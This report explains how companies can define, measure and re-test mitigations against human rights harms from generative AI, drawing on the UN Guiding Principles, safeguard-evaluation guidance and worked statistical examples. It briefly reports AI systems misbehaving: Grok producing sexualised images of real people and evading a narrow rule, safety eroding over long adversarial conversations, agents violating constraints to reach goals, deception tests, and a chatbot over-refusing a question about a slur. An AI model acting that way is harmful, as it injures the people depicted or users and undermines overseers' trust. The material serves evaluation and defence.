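# Checking whether human rights mitigations for generative AI work, and deciding when to change them

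## Human rights mitigations and why one test is not enough

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, are two widely used examples. A developer trains a model on very large collections of existing material, and the model composes its answers from the statistical patterns it learned. Nobody writes these answers in advance. Developers often cannot work out afterwards why a model gave a particular output, according to *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) by the nonprofit consultancy BSR.

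Companies adopt mitigations, which are measures that make a harm to people less likely or less severe. Some mitigations are safeguards, which are technical measures inside the model or product, such as a filter. Nobody can tell whether a mitigation works from its design alone. Someone has to observe what the system does, and those observations may no longer hold a few months later.

### Harms to people's rights

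Human rights are the entitlements that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and later treaties recognise for every person. Generative AI can damage several of them at once. In the last days of 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking Grok, a chatbot with an account there, to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. It also reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of just over three million sexualised images of women, men and children. The group estimated that 23,000 of these showed children, based on finding 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000,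 so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

These people lost control of their own likeness, which affects their privacy and, for many, their safety. The burden also fell unequally. AI Forensics reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 81 percent of the Grok images of people in minimal clothing showed people who presented as women.

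Other harms start earlier, in the training data. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) argues that developers violate privacy and enable discrimination when they scrape the web for training data. BSR notes, for example, that a model may leak personal information from its training data, and that a model trained on dated text may assume that anyone called "Max" is a man.

Access to information can suffer too, sometimes because of measures companies take against other harms. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot refusing to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur. It also offers a method for handling such conflicts between rights.

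The person at risk may never have used the product. CIVICUS LENS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) describes 38 lawsuits in a US federal court, including one from the government of British Columbia, that accuse OpenAI of failing to warn police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. These are accusations, but they show why "affected people" has to cover far more than a company's customers.

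### Five kinds of mitigation

BSR's guide to risk mitigation sorts the available measures into five kinds. The examples below adapt its categories to the cases above.

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Data, model training and product design | A developer gives a model extra training so that it refuses to undress people in photographs |
| Policy | Rules for users, customers and staff, with their enforcement | A contract forbids a customer to edit pictures of real people without their consent |
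| Process | Routines that find and address risks over time | Reviewers pass conversations about planned violence to a committee that can act |
| Transparency | Information about the system, its risks and its proper use | A developer publishes the languages in which it tested a filter |
| Collaborative | Joint work on problems that no company can solve alone | Competing companies agree on a common standard for testing image tools |

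In BSR's experience, practitioners concentrate on technical measures and policies and neglect other kinds of mitigation. This habit can also distort how they check whether mitigations work. Engineers can test a model's refusals by sending it a few thousand requests, but this doesn't test a review team. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. Even if the reviewers judged every message they read correctly, the mitigation would still fail because there are too few of them. Staffing is also in question at xAI. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

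### What the UN Guiding Principles ask

The main international standard in this area is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a set of 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They set out what the UN expects of every business, whatever its size or sector, but create no new obligations in international law. Their central element is human rights due diligence, a four-step process.

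Suppose a hospital wants to put a chatbot on its website. It first assesses whom the chatbot might harm and how, consulting patients, who might worry about bad advice in an emergency. It then acts on its findings by giving a named person the responsibility and the budget, and by having the chatbot pass any mention of chest pain to a nurse. Next, it tracks whether these measures work. Finally, it tells patients and the public what it does about the risk, in enough detail for them to judge whether that is adequate.

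The cycle has no end point, because risks change as a business and its surroundings change. Principle 17 therefore calls for ongoing due diligence. The commentary to Principle 18 calls for a fresh assessment before a new activity, before a major change such as a product launch or entry into a new market, when the surroundings shift, and periodically in any case. A company that checks its chatbot only once, at release, therefore meets only part of the standard. Guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2026 applies due diligence to AI specifically.

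Under Principle 20, companies should track whether they are really addressing the harm. They should use both quantitative and qualitative indicators, and draw on feedback from inside and outside the company, including from affected people. For the hospital, a quantitative indicator would be the share of chest-pain messages that reach a nurse. A qualitative one might come from interviews with patients who gave up halfway. Nurses can give feedback from inside the hospital, but only patients can explain that they described the pain in words the chatbot did not recognise.

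The commentary also calls for particular effort on behalf of people at heightened risk of marginalisation, and suggests splitting data by gender where relevant. An average can hide poor results for a small group. If the chatbot serves 95 percent of patients well, the remaining 5 percent may be mostly people who speak another language at home. Patterns in complaints can also expose a systemic fault. Under Principle 29, companies should run or join a grievance mechanism, a channel through which affected people can complain and obtain a remedy.

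Principle 20 is easier to endorse than to carry out. The archived reference page *Guiding Principle 20* covers 19 countries' national action plans on business and human rights, and lists no reference to the principle for 16 of them. Norway's plan, one of the exceptions, records that many companies find it hard to identify appropriate indicators.

### Severity, and who must act

Companies cannot look into every possible harm at once. Under Principle 24, they should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to repair. Severity has three parts: how grave the harm is for the person, how many people it reaches, and how far a remedy could put them back where they were. Popular AI products nearly always reach a very large number of people, as BSR observes, so gravity and reparability tend to determine which harms come first. A sexualised picture of a child is severe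 on both counts, since strangers can copy it within minutes and nobody can recall the copies. Refusing to answer a question about a slur also matters, but the user can look the answer up elsewhere. Severity is relative, so it is used to rank a company's harms against one another. People disagree about whether the company may then leave the lesser ones alone.

Who has to act depends on how the company is involved, and the UN Guiding Principles distinguish three positions.

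A company *causes* a harm when its own acts or omissions are enough to produce it. BSR's example is a security firm that designs a generative AI surveillance tool and uses it on political dissidents. Such a firm must stop causing the harm and owes its victims a remedy.

A company *contributes* when it enables or encourages someone else to do the harm, like a data supplier that knowingly sells a developer large amounts of discriminatory text. It must end its contribution, use whatever influence it has over the others involved (the Principles call this leverage), and provide a remedy.

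A company is *directly linked* to a harm when its only connection to the harm is through its products, services or business relationships. BSR gives the example of a developer whose well-protected chatbot is "jailbroken", or tricked into ignoring its safeguards, and then used in a disinformation campaign. The developer must use its leverage but does not itself have to provide a remedy.

That last example depends on the chatbot being "well-protected". BSR, following a UN paper on technology companies, treats the quality of due diligence as one factor that separates contributing to a harm from merely being linked to it. A developer that knew of a harm, or should have known, and did nothing may have contributed to it. If the chatbot's protections were sound at release but have since weakened while nobody checked, the developer may have moved from being linked to the harm to contributing to it,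 and victims may now have a claim to a remedy. This concerns what the company owes under the Principles, which are separate from legal liability, so a court might reach a different answer. The framework suggests that Grok's developer at least contributed to the harm, because although users typed the requests, the product made and published the pictures.

The company that sees a problem often cannot fix it. To keep a chatbot from producing hate speech, one company may need to change the application's filter, another to retrain the underlying model and a third to clean the data. The model's developer also has to limit how much it restricts the model, because it sells to customers with very different purposes, and BSR notes that content that is harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another. Deployers, the organisations that use a system without having built the model, are closest to the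 people affected but frequently lack the technical means to fix the problems they see.

### Why a mitigation stops working

A test result applies to one version of a model, in one product, with one set of questions from one kind of user. If any of these changes, we can only guess whether the result still holds.

Developers change the model constantly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether a model working on its own will break the rules to get its result. The violation measure fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. Most of these changes are within sampling noise, but two are clear increases. Grok rose from 40.0 to 62.8 percent between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and OpenAI's GPT rose by 14.9 percentage points. Three other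 families did less severe harm than before but did not clearly break the rules less often.

Studies of mental health conversations also have mixed results. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), newer versions generally showed less concerning behaviour than older ones from the same family, with Grok again the exception. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared GPT generations, found that the older GPT-4o gave the safest advice. Empathy scores stayed flat across those generations, so a company tracking only empathy would have missed the difference in safety. The two studies' findings can both be right because they score different things.

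Small updates are also risky. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how extra training for one narrow task may change what a model refuses in unrelated areas. A deployer may not know that an update has happened. *Silent Updates* (2026) therefore asks whether model providers disclose which version runs behind the chatbot, and whether they repeat and republish their safety evaluation when they change the version.

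Users change even when the model stays the same. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines 15,555 real health conversations from four countries. Risk rose with age in Nigeria, fell with age in Brazil and peaked among people aged 26 to 35 in India and Pakistan. Extra protection for older users, based on the Nigerian evidence, would miss the younger Brazilians who need it most. The study also scored conversations twice, once with information about the user and once without. In roughly a third of them, that information changed which chatbot message was rated worst, so a test with anonymous questions can miss the most dangerous answer.

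Volume matters too. Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk drew attention to its image editing by posting a picture of himself in a bikini, and about fourteen times as many in the next nine. A filter that missed the same share of requests in both periods would let through about fourteen times as many harmful pictures in the second.

Some people will also try to defeat a mitigation, and BSR treats such attempts as a certainty. Persistence may be enough. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe responses fell from nearly all in the opening turns to roughly 45 percent by the eleventh. A narrow rule is easier to get around. In January 2026, X announced that nobody could ask Grok's account on X for images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis any longer. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly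 ignored requests for bikinis and produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits instead. A tester who only repeated the old requests would therefore have recorded a success.

X's new limits also did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the Grok platform. The problem began earlier, when X built Grok into its service. According to Vergnolle, none of the three annual risk reports that X had produced under EU law assessed Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission is now formally investigating whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok, as its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender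 systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in January.

A version of a product made for a new audience needs its own check, even if the original product has passed one. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested that product and found failures in five key areas. A version in a new language also needs its own check, because a filter trained on English examples of abuse may not recognise abuse in Hausa or Urdu, and repeating the English test would not reveal this.

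Some faults appear even when nothing has changed, under conditions that the original testers did not try. X had age gates to keep children away from pornography. While investigating the platform, Ofcom, the British regulator, found that in certain circumstances users who had not proved they were adults could still see the material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that X closed the gap as soon as the regulator raised it.

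## Stating what a mitigation should achieve

A company's promise to "respect privacy" is too vague to test. Before anyone can check a mitigation, the company has to turn the promise into a claim about a particular harm to particular people. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) points out that broad concepts such as fairness have several reasonable definitions, and that evaluations often don't define them.

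### From a duty to a claim

Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot sometimes reveals where private individuals live, because the training data contained their addresses. It could commit itself to this claim, in which the figures are fictional:

> In the English and Spanish versions of the chat app, with web search switched off, at most 1 in 100 answers to a request for a private person's home address will contain the correct address. Without the mitigation, 8 in 100 do.

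Testing can show this claim to be false. If testers obtain 30 correct addresses from 1,000 Spanish answers, the claim is false for Spanish, however well the chatbot does in English. The wording also excludes anything the chatbot finds through web search, as well as wrong addresses, which leak nothing but could still send a stranger to somebody else's door.

*ASSERT*, an audit method from Microsoft (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), specifies four things for any measurement: the concept, the unit, the population that the result should describe, and the quantity to estimate. The unit is easy to overlook. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of containing the address, the developer could truthfully report a rate of 1 percent per answer, but a stalker who asks ten times would have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, of getting it.

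People outside the engineering team should have a say in what the concept means. *Position* (2025), a paper on measurement, separates the debate over what a concept should mean from the debate over whether an instrument measures it well, so that people with no technical training can join the first. A woman hiding from a former husband might point out that her street name is as dangerous to reveal as her full address. The developer would then have to count partial addresses too.

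The claim also needs to include a deadline and how many people should benefit. The *Indicator Design Tool* (2021), a workbook from Shift, a nonprofit that specialises in the UN Guiding Principles, builds a target from the company's deadline, the number or share of people who should benefit, the improvement in their lives, and the information that would show that improvement.

How far the harm should fall depends on the decision that the result will inform, such as whether to release the Spanish version. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to start from that decision. Thresholds must be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the danger, and leave experts little room to disagree about whether a result has crossed them. The paper also recommends that everyone agree on the threshold at the design stage. Its examples come from cybersecurity,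 but the advice applies here too, because a team that measures 1.4 in 100 after building the product will be tempted to decide that 1.4 is close enough.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for developers. An image tool like the one used to undress people in images on X can serve as an example.

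1. **State the requirements.** The developer rewrites its usage rules as demands on its own safeguards. "Users may not make sexual images of real people" binds the users. "The safeguards must prevent users from making sexual images of real people" binds the developer. It should add whom it expects to try, perhaps a curious teenager or a forum that shares tricks, and any assumptions it makes.
2. **Write a safeguards plan.** The plan lists system safeguards, which stop someone with access from getting the harmful output (a filter on finished images), access safeguards, which keep such people out altogether (account bans), and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective (staff who watch for new tricks and close the gaps).
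3. **Document the evidence.** The developer can use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the safeguards fail, as well as fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** The developer commits itself to testing the safeguards again at regular intervals after release, and to adopting better test methods as they appear.
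5. **Judge whether it all suffices.** The developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The Institute sees value in sharing it with outside reviewers and in publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

The fifth step leaves open how much protection is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises one possible answer, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In this one, red teamers estimate the effort needed to get past the safeguards, and a mathematical model converts that into an estimate of how much real misuse the safeguards deter. After release, the developer monitors for signs of rising risk, for instance by paying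 people who report new ways around the safeguards.

When the harm is personal, the weakest part of this argument is inferring how many people will be deterred from how much effort is required. Even if red teamers establish that a sexual image takes two hours to produce, they cannot establish how many people would spend that long on it. A vengeful former partner may be more patient than a stranger.

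### Harms without an attacker

The five steps come from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which addresses deliberate misuse. It covers technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank job applicants is not misusing it, and red teamers who try to break the chatbot may never notice that it ranks applicants with foreign names lower. The five steps can still be used for such harms, but the requirements have to contain more than they do for misuse.

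For *discrimination*, the requirement has to name the groups and the largest difference between them the company will tolerate. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) can help a company choose the groups. It covers people disadvantaged by laws or by social customs, people in difficult circumstances such as poverty or disability, and people who need to stay hidden and so may not speak up. One stereotyped picture of a nurse may do little harm, but BSR warns that an image generator that consistently produces such pictures can do serious harm over time. Because each picture may look acceptable alone, a tester has to examine a large set together.

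A *privacy* requirement has to cover people who never use the product, and the harms that follow from a leak. BSR describes a case that affects several rights. A chatbot exposes someone's personal data, another person uses the data to publish the victim's private details, and a third party then attacks the victim. A severity rating based only on the leaked data would leave out the attack.

*Accidental harm* comes from ordinary use rather than an attack. For example, a parent may ask for a child's medicine dose in a language that the model handles badly. The useful measure is how often the model gives a wrong dose in such conversations and how dangerous that dose is, because the error takes almost no effort to provoke. The plan should also include non-technical measures such as staff review, which may be the only protection when nobody has done anything that a filter could recognise as suspicious.

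### From activity to outcome

A company with a precise requirement can still measure the wrong thing. Shift's workbook describes a chain from a company's resources and activities to their immediate outputs, then to people's behaviour, and finally to outcomes for people. For the image tool, engineers install a filter (activity), the filter blocks requests (output), users stop trying to make sexual images of real people (behaviour), and fewer people find such images of themselves (outcome).

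Each link depends on an assumption that may be wrong. The filter may run but block the wrong requests, or users may rephrase blocked requests until one gets through. Users may also move to a competitor's tool, in which case behaviour inside the app improves but the victims are no better off. Shift describes the same problem with forced labour, where a company can remove it from its own supply chain while the workers end up in forced labour elsewhere.

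Shift therefore recommends at least one indicator for every link. If the outcome fails to improve, the company can find out which link failed. A single number from an early link is hard to interpret. If the number of blocked requests doubles, for example, the filter could have improved, or twice as many people could be making such requests.

Companies nevertheless tend to measure the early links, judging by research on the indicators that investors use. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Putting The ‘S’ In ESG* (2017) studied 12 frameworks and found that 92 percent of measures covered companies' governance structures without evaluating whether the structures worked. Little had changed by 2024. Shift's *Strengthening the S in ESG* (2024) analysed almost 1,300 indicators and found 60 outcome indicators among those of five major data firms. All 60 concerned companies' own workforces,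 and none directly measured outcomes for people affected by a company's products. These indicators rate companies in general, so they do not prove that AI developers do the same internally, but the reasons for the pattern apply to AI developers too.

Setting targets for its own activities feels safer to a company than setting them for outcomes, because it controls its activities. Outcomes affect many people in different places and change quickly, and there are few agreed methods for measuring them. Sometimes the law forbids a company to collect the data it needs, such as people's ethnicity. Rating firms also want figures they can compare across industries, but meaningful outcomes usually depend on local circumstances.

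As a compromise, Shift suggests measuring behaviour. Data on what people do is easier to obtain than data on how their lives have changed, and it predicts outcomes better than a count of policies or training sessions. Measuring behaviour works only if the company has evidence that the behaviour leads to the outcome, so Shift also suggests checking outcomes directly in samples that include the people most at risk.

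Targets also create a risk, because people start to work towards the number. If a factory has to reduce complaints, managers may relabel them as "questions" or discourage workers from complaining. According to Shift's *The S in ESG*, about 8 percent of the social indicators that data firms use risk encouraging poor behaviour of this kind. Similarly, if an AI company rewards a team for fewer abuse reports, the team could hide the report button.

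### A model evaluation built on the UN Guiding Principles

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) presents a three-stage framework for turning the UN Guiding Principles into measurements. The evaluator chooses a real setting and a task in which a model's output could damage rights, designs metrics for that task, and then interprets the results separately for each right.

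The metrics correspond to the parts of severity and to likelihood. A grade for how bad an output is represents the gravity of the harm, differences between groups represent its reach, and the share of bad outputs represents its likelihood. Whether a harm can be undone is assessed only at the last stage, because it depends on who uses the model. For example, a newspaper with careful editors can catch a bad headline before anyone reads it.

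Raman and colleagues used headlines as their test case. Newsrooms already use models to write headlines, and many people read only the headline of an article. The researchers took 14 news articles about Donald Trump's false claim, made in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. They had five models write headlines for the articles, using 12 versions of the instruction, and sorted the headlines by whether they corrected the falsehood.

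Overall, 53.3 percent of headlines explicitly stated that the claim was false, 28.2 percent discredited it indirectly and 18.5 percent did not correct it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, with 13.8 percent uncorrected, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 24.8 percent. The second right they examined was freedom of thought, for which they measured whether a headline shifted the political slant of the original. Headlines significantly amplified the slant in 3.0 percent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 percent.

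Claude looks worse for Haitians than Llama if the denominator is uncorrected headlines, but better if it is all headlines. When Claude failed to correct the claim, 72.8 percent of its headlines mentioned Haitians, the highest share of any model, and Raman and colleagues treat this as an added risk to that group. But Claude failed less often than Llama, and uncorrected headlines that mentioned Haitians made up about 10 percent of all its headlines (0.138 × 0.728). Even if Llama's uncorrected headlines mentioned Haitians only 51.9 percent of the time, the lowest share for any model, its figure would be almost 13 percent.

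The indicator is fairly rough. Two of the researchers labelled 120 of the generated headlines by hand and agreed well with each other, but the keyword method they used for the rest matched the human labels only 78.6 percent of the time. Small differences between the models in the middle of the ranking are therefore unreliable. Their examples of uncorrected headlines also include one about the mayor of Findlay, another Ohio city, managing a growing Haitian population. It does not mention pets, so whether it spreads the falsehood is debatable.

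Raman and colleagues judged the figures in context and rated the likelihood of harm as medium for access to information and high for freedom of thought. They warn that the metrics may need substantial changes before they can be used in fields such as healthcare. A company could use the framework to choose its indicators, but it would also need a limit set in advance and a baseline to tell whether a mitigation has failed.

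### Baselines and valid indicators

A baseline is the value of an indicator without the mitigation, or before a change to it. It has to come from the same test as the later result. Fogliato and colleagues showed why with 120 simulated conversations in which GPT-5.5 had opportunities to deceive a user. A second model, the grader, judged whether each conversation complied with the rules. The compliance rate was 80 percent with Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader and 95 percent with Grok 4.3 grading the same conversations. A company that used Opus for the baseline and Grok for the follow-up would report a 15-point improvement in a system that had not changed.

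Compliance also depends on which model simulates the user. It rose from 82 to above 90 percent when GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Grok. Rerunning the conversations with every choice held constant gave results between 82 and 87 percent, so an improvement of three or four points could be chance.

Changing the underlying model makes the comparison even harder. GPT-5.5 scored 82 percent to Opus 4.7's 64 percent when GPT-5.5 was the grader, but Opus scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 80 percent when Opus was the grader. A company that replaces one model with the other cannot rely on a single grader to determine whether the replacement is safer.

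A steady indicator can still be invalid, meaning that it does not measure what it is meant to measure. As graders, GPT-5.5 and Opus gave the GPT-5.5 chatbot almost the same score, but they disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations. Opus more often flagged the chatbot for giving way under pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual errors. Someone has to decide which of these the company means by deception. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that metrics must apply to real-world performance and that evaluators must keep refining them. Evaluators can trust an output indicator in Shift's chain when behaviour and outcomes change with it.

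### A worked example: users in crisis

When someone who is thinking of suicide writes to a general-purpose chatbot, the rights to life and health are at stake. The developer should aim for a good reply rather than a refusal to talk. For each of the 718 English conversations in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a clinician specified what a good reply should do. The user messages came from clinicians and crisis counsellors, and the study tested 25 models on the conversations.

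The models recognised danger better than they acted on it. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource action, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3 percent of conversations. In most of these conversations the model still offered some route to human help, but in 5.5 percent it never did.

This gap is a flawed target because it counts only the conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis, so a chatbot could improve its score by failing to recognise the difficult cases. Llama 4 Maverick met just 20.2 percent of the recognition criteria, and a gap rate would leave out most of those failures. The developer should instead measure *complete replies*, the share of all crisis conversations in which the final reply both recognises the crisis and takes every resource action the clinicians specified.

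It also has to define recognition strictly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) scores a conversation by giving the chatbot one point for each risky turn it recognises and half a point for each it partly recognises, then dividing the total by the number of risky turns. A score of at least 0.15 classes the whole conversation as "partially recognized", so a chatbot could qualify by partly recognising 30 percent of the risky turns and missing the rest.

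The developer now writes its claim. All figures for this product are fictional, including those for behaviour and outcomes.

> By 30 June, at least 70 percent of the English app's replies to users who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm will be complete, up from 50 percent, and at least 60 percent will be complete where the disclosure is indirect. At least 6 percent of these users will contact a helpline from the app, up from 4 percent, and at least 40 percent of those who answer a follow-up survey will report getting support within a week, up from 30 percent. If any figure falls short, the mitigation has failed.

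It adds new crisis instructions and a helpline directory, then repeats the baseline test of 300 direct and 100 indirect disclosures.

| Link | Indicator | Baseline | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Conversations that run on the new version | 0% | No target | 100% |
| Output | Complete replies, all 400 test conversations | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Output | Complete replies, 100 indirect disclosures | 30% | 60% | 38% |
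| Behaviour | Users in crisis who contact a helpline from the app | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Outcome | Survey respondents who got support within a week | 30% | 40% | 31% |

The activity has no target because Shift advises against setting targets that early in the chain. The developer still records it, because poor results would not show that the mitigation had failed if half the users were still on the old version.

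The mitigation has failed by the developer's own rule, though a company that checked only the overall output would call it a success. In the table, direct disclosures raised the average, with 254 complete replies out of 300, while people who only hinted at their distress gained little. If most real users hint, the test contained too many direct disclosures, and that alone could explain why so few more people sought help. Measurements of crisis conversations in live use, such as OpenAI's, could show how many users hint and how many disclose directly. Another possible reason is that the directory lists helplines that nobody answers at night, which the developer can check by calling them.

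The figures also need checking. Rein and colleagues had three models grade each reply by majority vote and compared the verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the models' verdict agreed with the individual clinicians at 0.73 on average, and the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.64. However, Rein and colleagues have only weak evidence that the total score matches a clinician's overall opinion of a reply, so the developer should also have clinicians judge some conversations as a whole. The developer could follow the method in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), in which three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it.

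The survey is the weakest of the measurements. Someone who died or is in hospital will not answer it, and someone who felt let down by the chatbot may have deleted the app. A result of 45 percent would describe only the people who were well enough, and willing, to reply.

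## Testing a mitigation before release

A developer can measure outputs before release, but can measure behaviour and outcomes only once real people use the system. The chatbot that leaks home addresses is a convenient example because people rarely disagree about whether an answer contains a correct address. Its developer promised to cut leaks in English and Spanish from 8 in 100 requests to at most 1 in 100. The figures for this chatbot are again fictional.

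### Building the test cases

The test requests should resemble what users will type. Some users ask outright where a named person lives. Others say they want to send the person flowers, or ask for the town first and the street three messages later. If most of the test requests are blunt, the failure rate will mostly reflect how the mitigation handles those. If the developer has real conversations from an earlier version, it should copy their mix of requests. Otherwise, it should report results for each kind of request separately. The test should also include harmless requests, such as one for the address of a dental practice, to check whether the mitigation blocks them.

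Testers need correct addresses to recognise a leak, so the test set is itself a list of where private people live. Using volunteers would solve the problem of consent, but if their addresses are not in the training data, the model cannot leak them and the test is too easy to pass. The developer has to find volunteers whose addresses are in the training data, or guard the list closely.

The engineers who build the mitigation should not see the final test requests. If they learn that nine requests still produce an address, they can fix those nine without fixing the underlying fault. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, recommends withholding even the process that generated the requests. SecureBio, which tests models for developers, gives them only summary scores and forbids them to train on any part of its tests. It also adds canary strings,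 which are unique pieces of text for tracing leaked test material. Engineers still need examples of failures to learn from, so the developer should give them a second set of requests for everyday use.

### Comparing results with and without the mitigation

The testers send the same requests to the chatbot with and without the mitigation, keeping the model version, settings and grader the same. Suppose they send 1,000 requests in Spanish, and 80 answers contain the correct address without the mitigation, compared with 9 with it.

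Comparing the answers request by request gives more information than comparing the two totals. Of the 80 requests that leaked at first, perhaps 73 no longer do and 7 still do. The other 2 leaks come from requests that leak only with the mitigation in place. These may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. They may also point to a fault in the mitigation, such as a refusal that repeats the address it is meant to withhold. Running both requests another twenty times with and without the mitigation would usually show which explanation is right.

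### One safeguard or the whole product

Suppose the chatbot is trained to withhold addresses and has a filter that checks its finished answers. Engineers can test the filter alone by feeding it 1,000 answers that contain an address and counting how many it misses. This test is quick and shows which safeguard to repair. But the number of addresses that reach users also depends on which answers the trained model produces.

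Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, describe how developers layer safeguards so that one can make up for flaws in another. Only a test of the complete product can show how much the second layer adds. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of harmful requests, the product should miss 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), but only if they fail independently. If both learned mainly from English examples, the Spanish requests that defeat one may also defeat the other, and the product could miss close to 10 percent.

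The claim should therefore be judged by testing the whole product, and the test has to cover every place where people can use it. For instance, X's limits on Grok's account did not apply in Grok's own app.

The AI Security Institute notes that testing all safeguards at once is often difficult. Account bans are a good example, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, and the results become erratic. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving bans switched off in the main test. The developer instead tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the bans. The combined figure is an estimate, so it would be sensible to check it with at least a small test in which every safeguard is switched on.

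### Grading the answers

A simple program can find complete addresses, but it will miss a description such as "the blue house opposite the church". Most harms are even harder to recognise, so developers use people or other models as graders. Fogliato and colleagues found that the choice of grading model alone can change a score, so the developer has to compare its grader with human judgement before relying on it.

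The run without the mitigation provides material for this check, because it produces many real leaks. Suppose human reviewers find that the grader catches 80 percent of the leaks and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, 1,000 answers contain 10 leaks. The grader flags 8 of them, along with about 20 of the 990 harmless answers, and so reports a failure rate of 2.8 percent. The developer can correct this figure:

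> true rate = (reported rate − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

Here the correction gives (0.028 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes in the grader's error rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of harmless answers instead of 2 percent, the corrected rate would be only 0.4 percent. When failures are rare, it is safer for people to read every flagged answer, and here there are only 28.

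The leaks that the grader missed are harder to find because they are scattered among the 972 answers it passed. Leaks that remain after the mitigation may be subtler than those in the first run, which would put the grader's real catch rate below 80 percent. The human reviewers should not know which version produced an answer, since they may check less carefully for leaks in the version that is supposed to be safe.

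For harms that come in degrees, Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model gives without safeguards). This scale needs care when the harm is a leak of personal information, because a street name without a house number might score only 0.5 even though the developer has to count partial addresses as leaks.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the testers run 300 requests and find no leak. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent, and smaller when *p* is higher, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. For *n* tests with no leak, the limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*.

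A chatbot that leaks nothing in 300 tests could still leak up to 10,000 times in a million requests for a private address. Lowering that limit to 100 leaks in a million takes about 30,000 tests without a leak. Requests for a private address may be a tiny part of what people ask the chatbot.

The same reasoning applies when some tests fail. The 9 leaks in 1,000 Spanish answers give an observed rate of 0.9 percent, but the upper limit is about 1.6 percent, so the result doesn't support a claim of "at most 1 in 100." To support that claim at 95 percent confidence, the test could have no more than 4 leaks in 1,000 answers. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5 percent, half of what the claim allows, would pass only about 44 percent of the time. A larger test would make it more likely to pass, so the developer should work out the size it needs before starting. It shouldn't settle for the observed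 rate because the test was too small, since that error would harm the people whose addresses leak.

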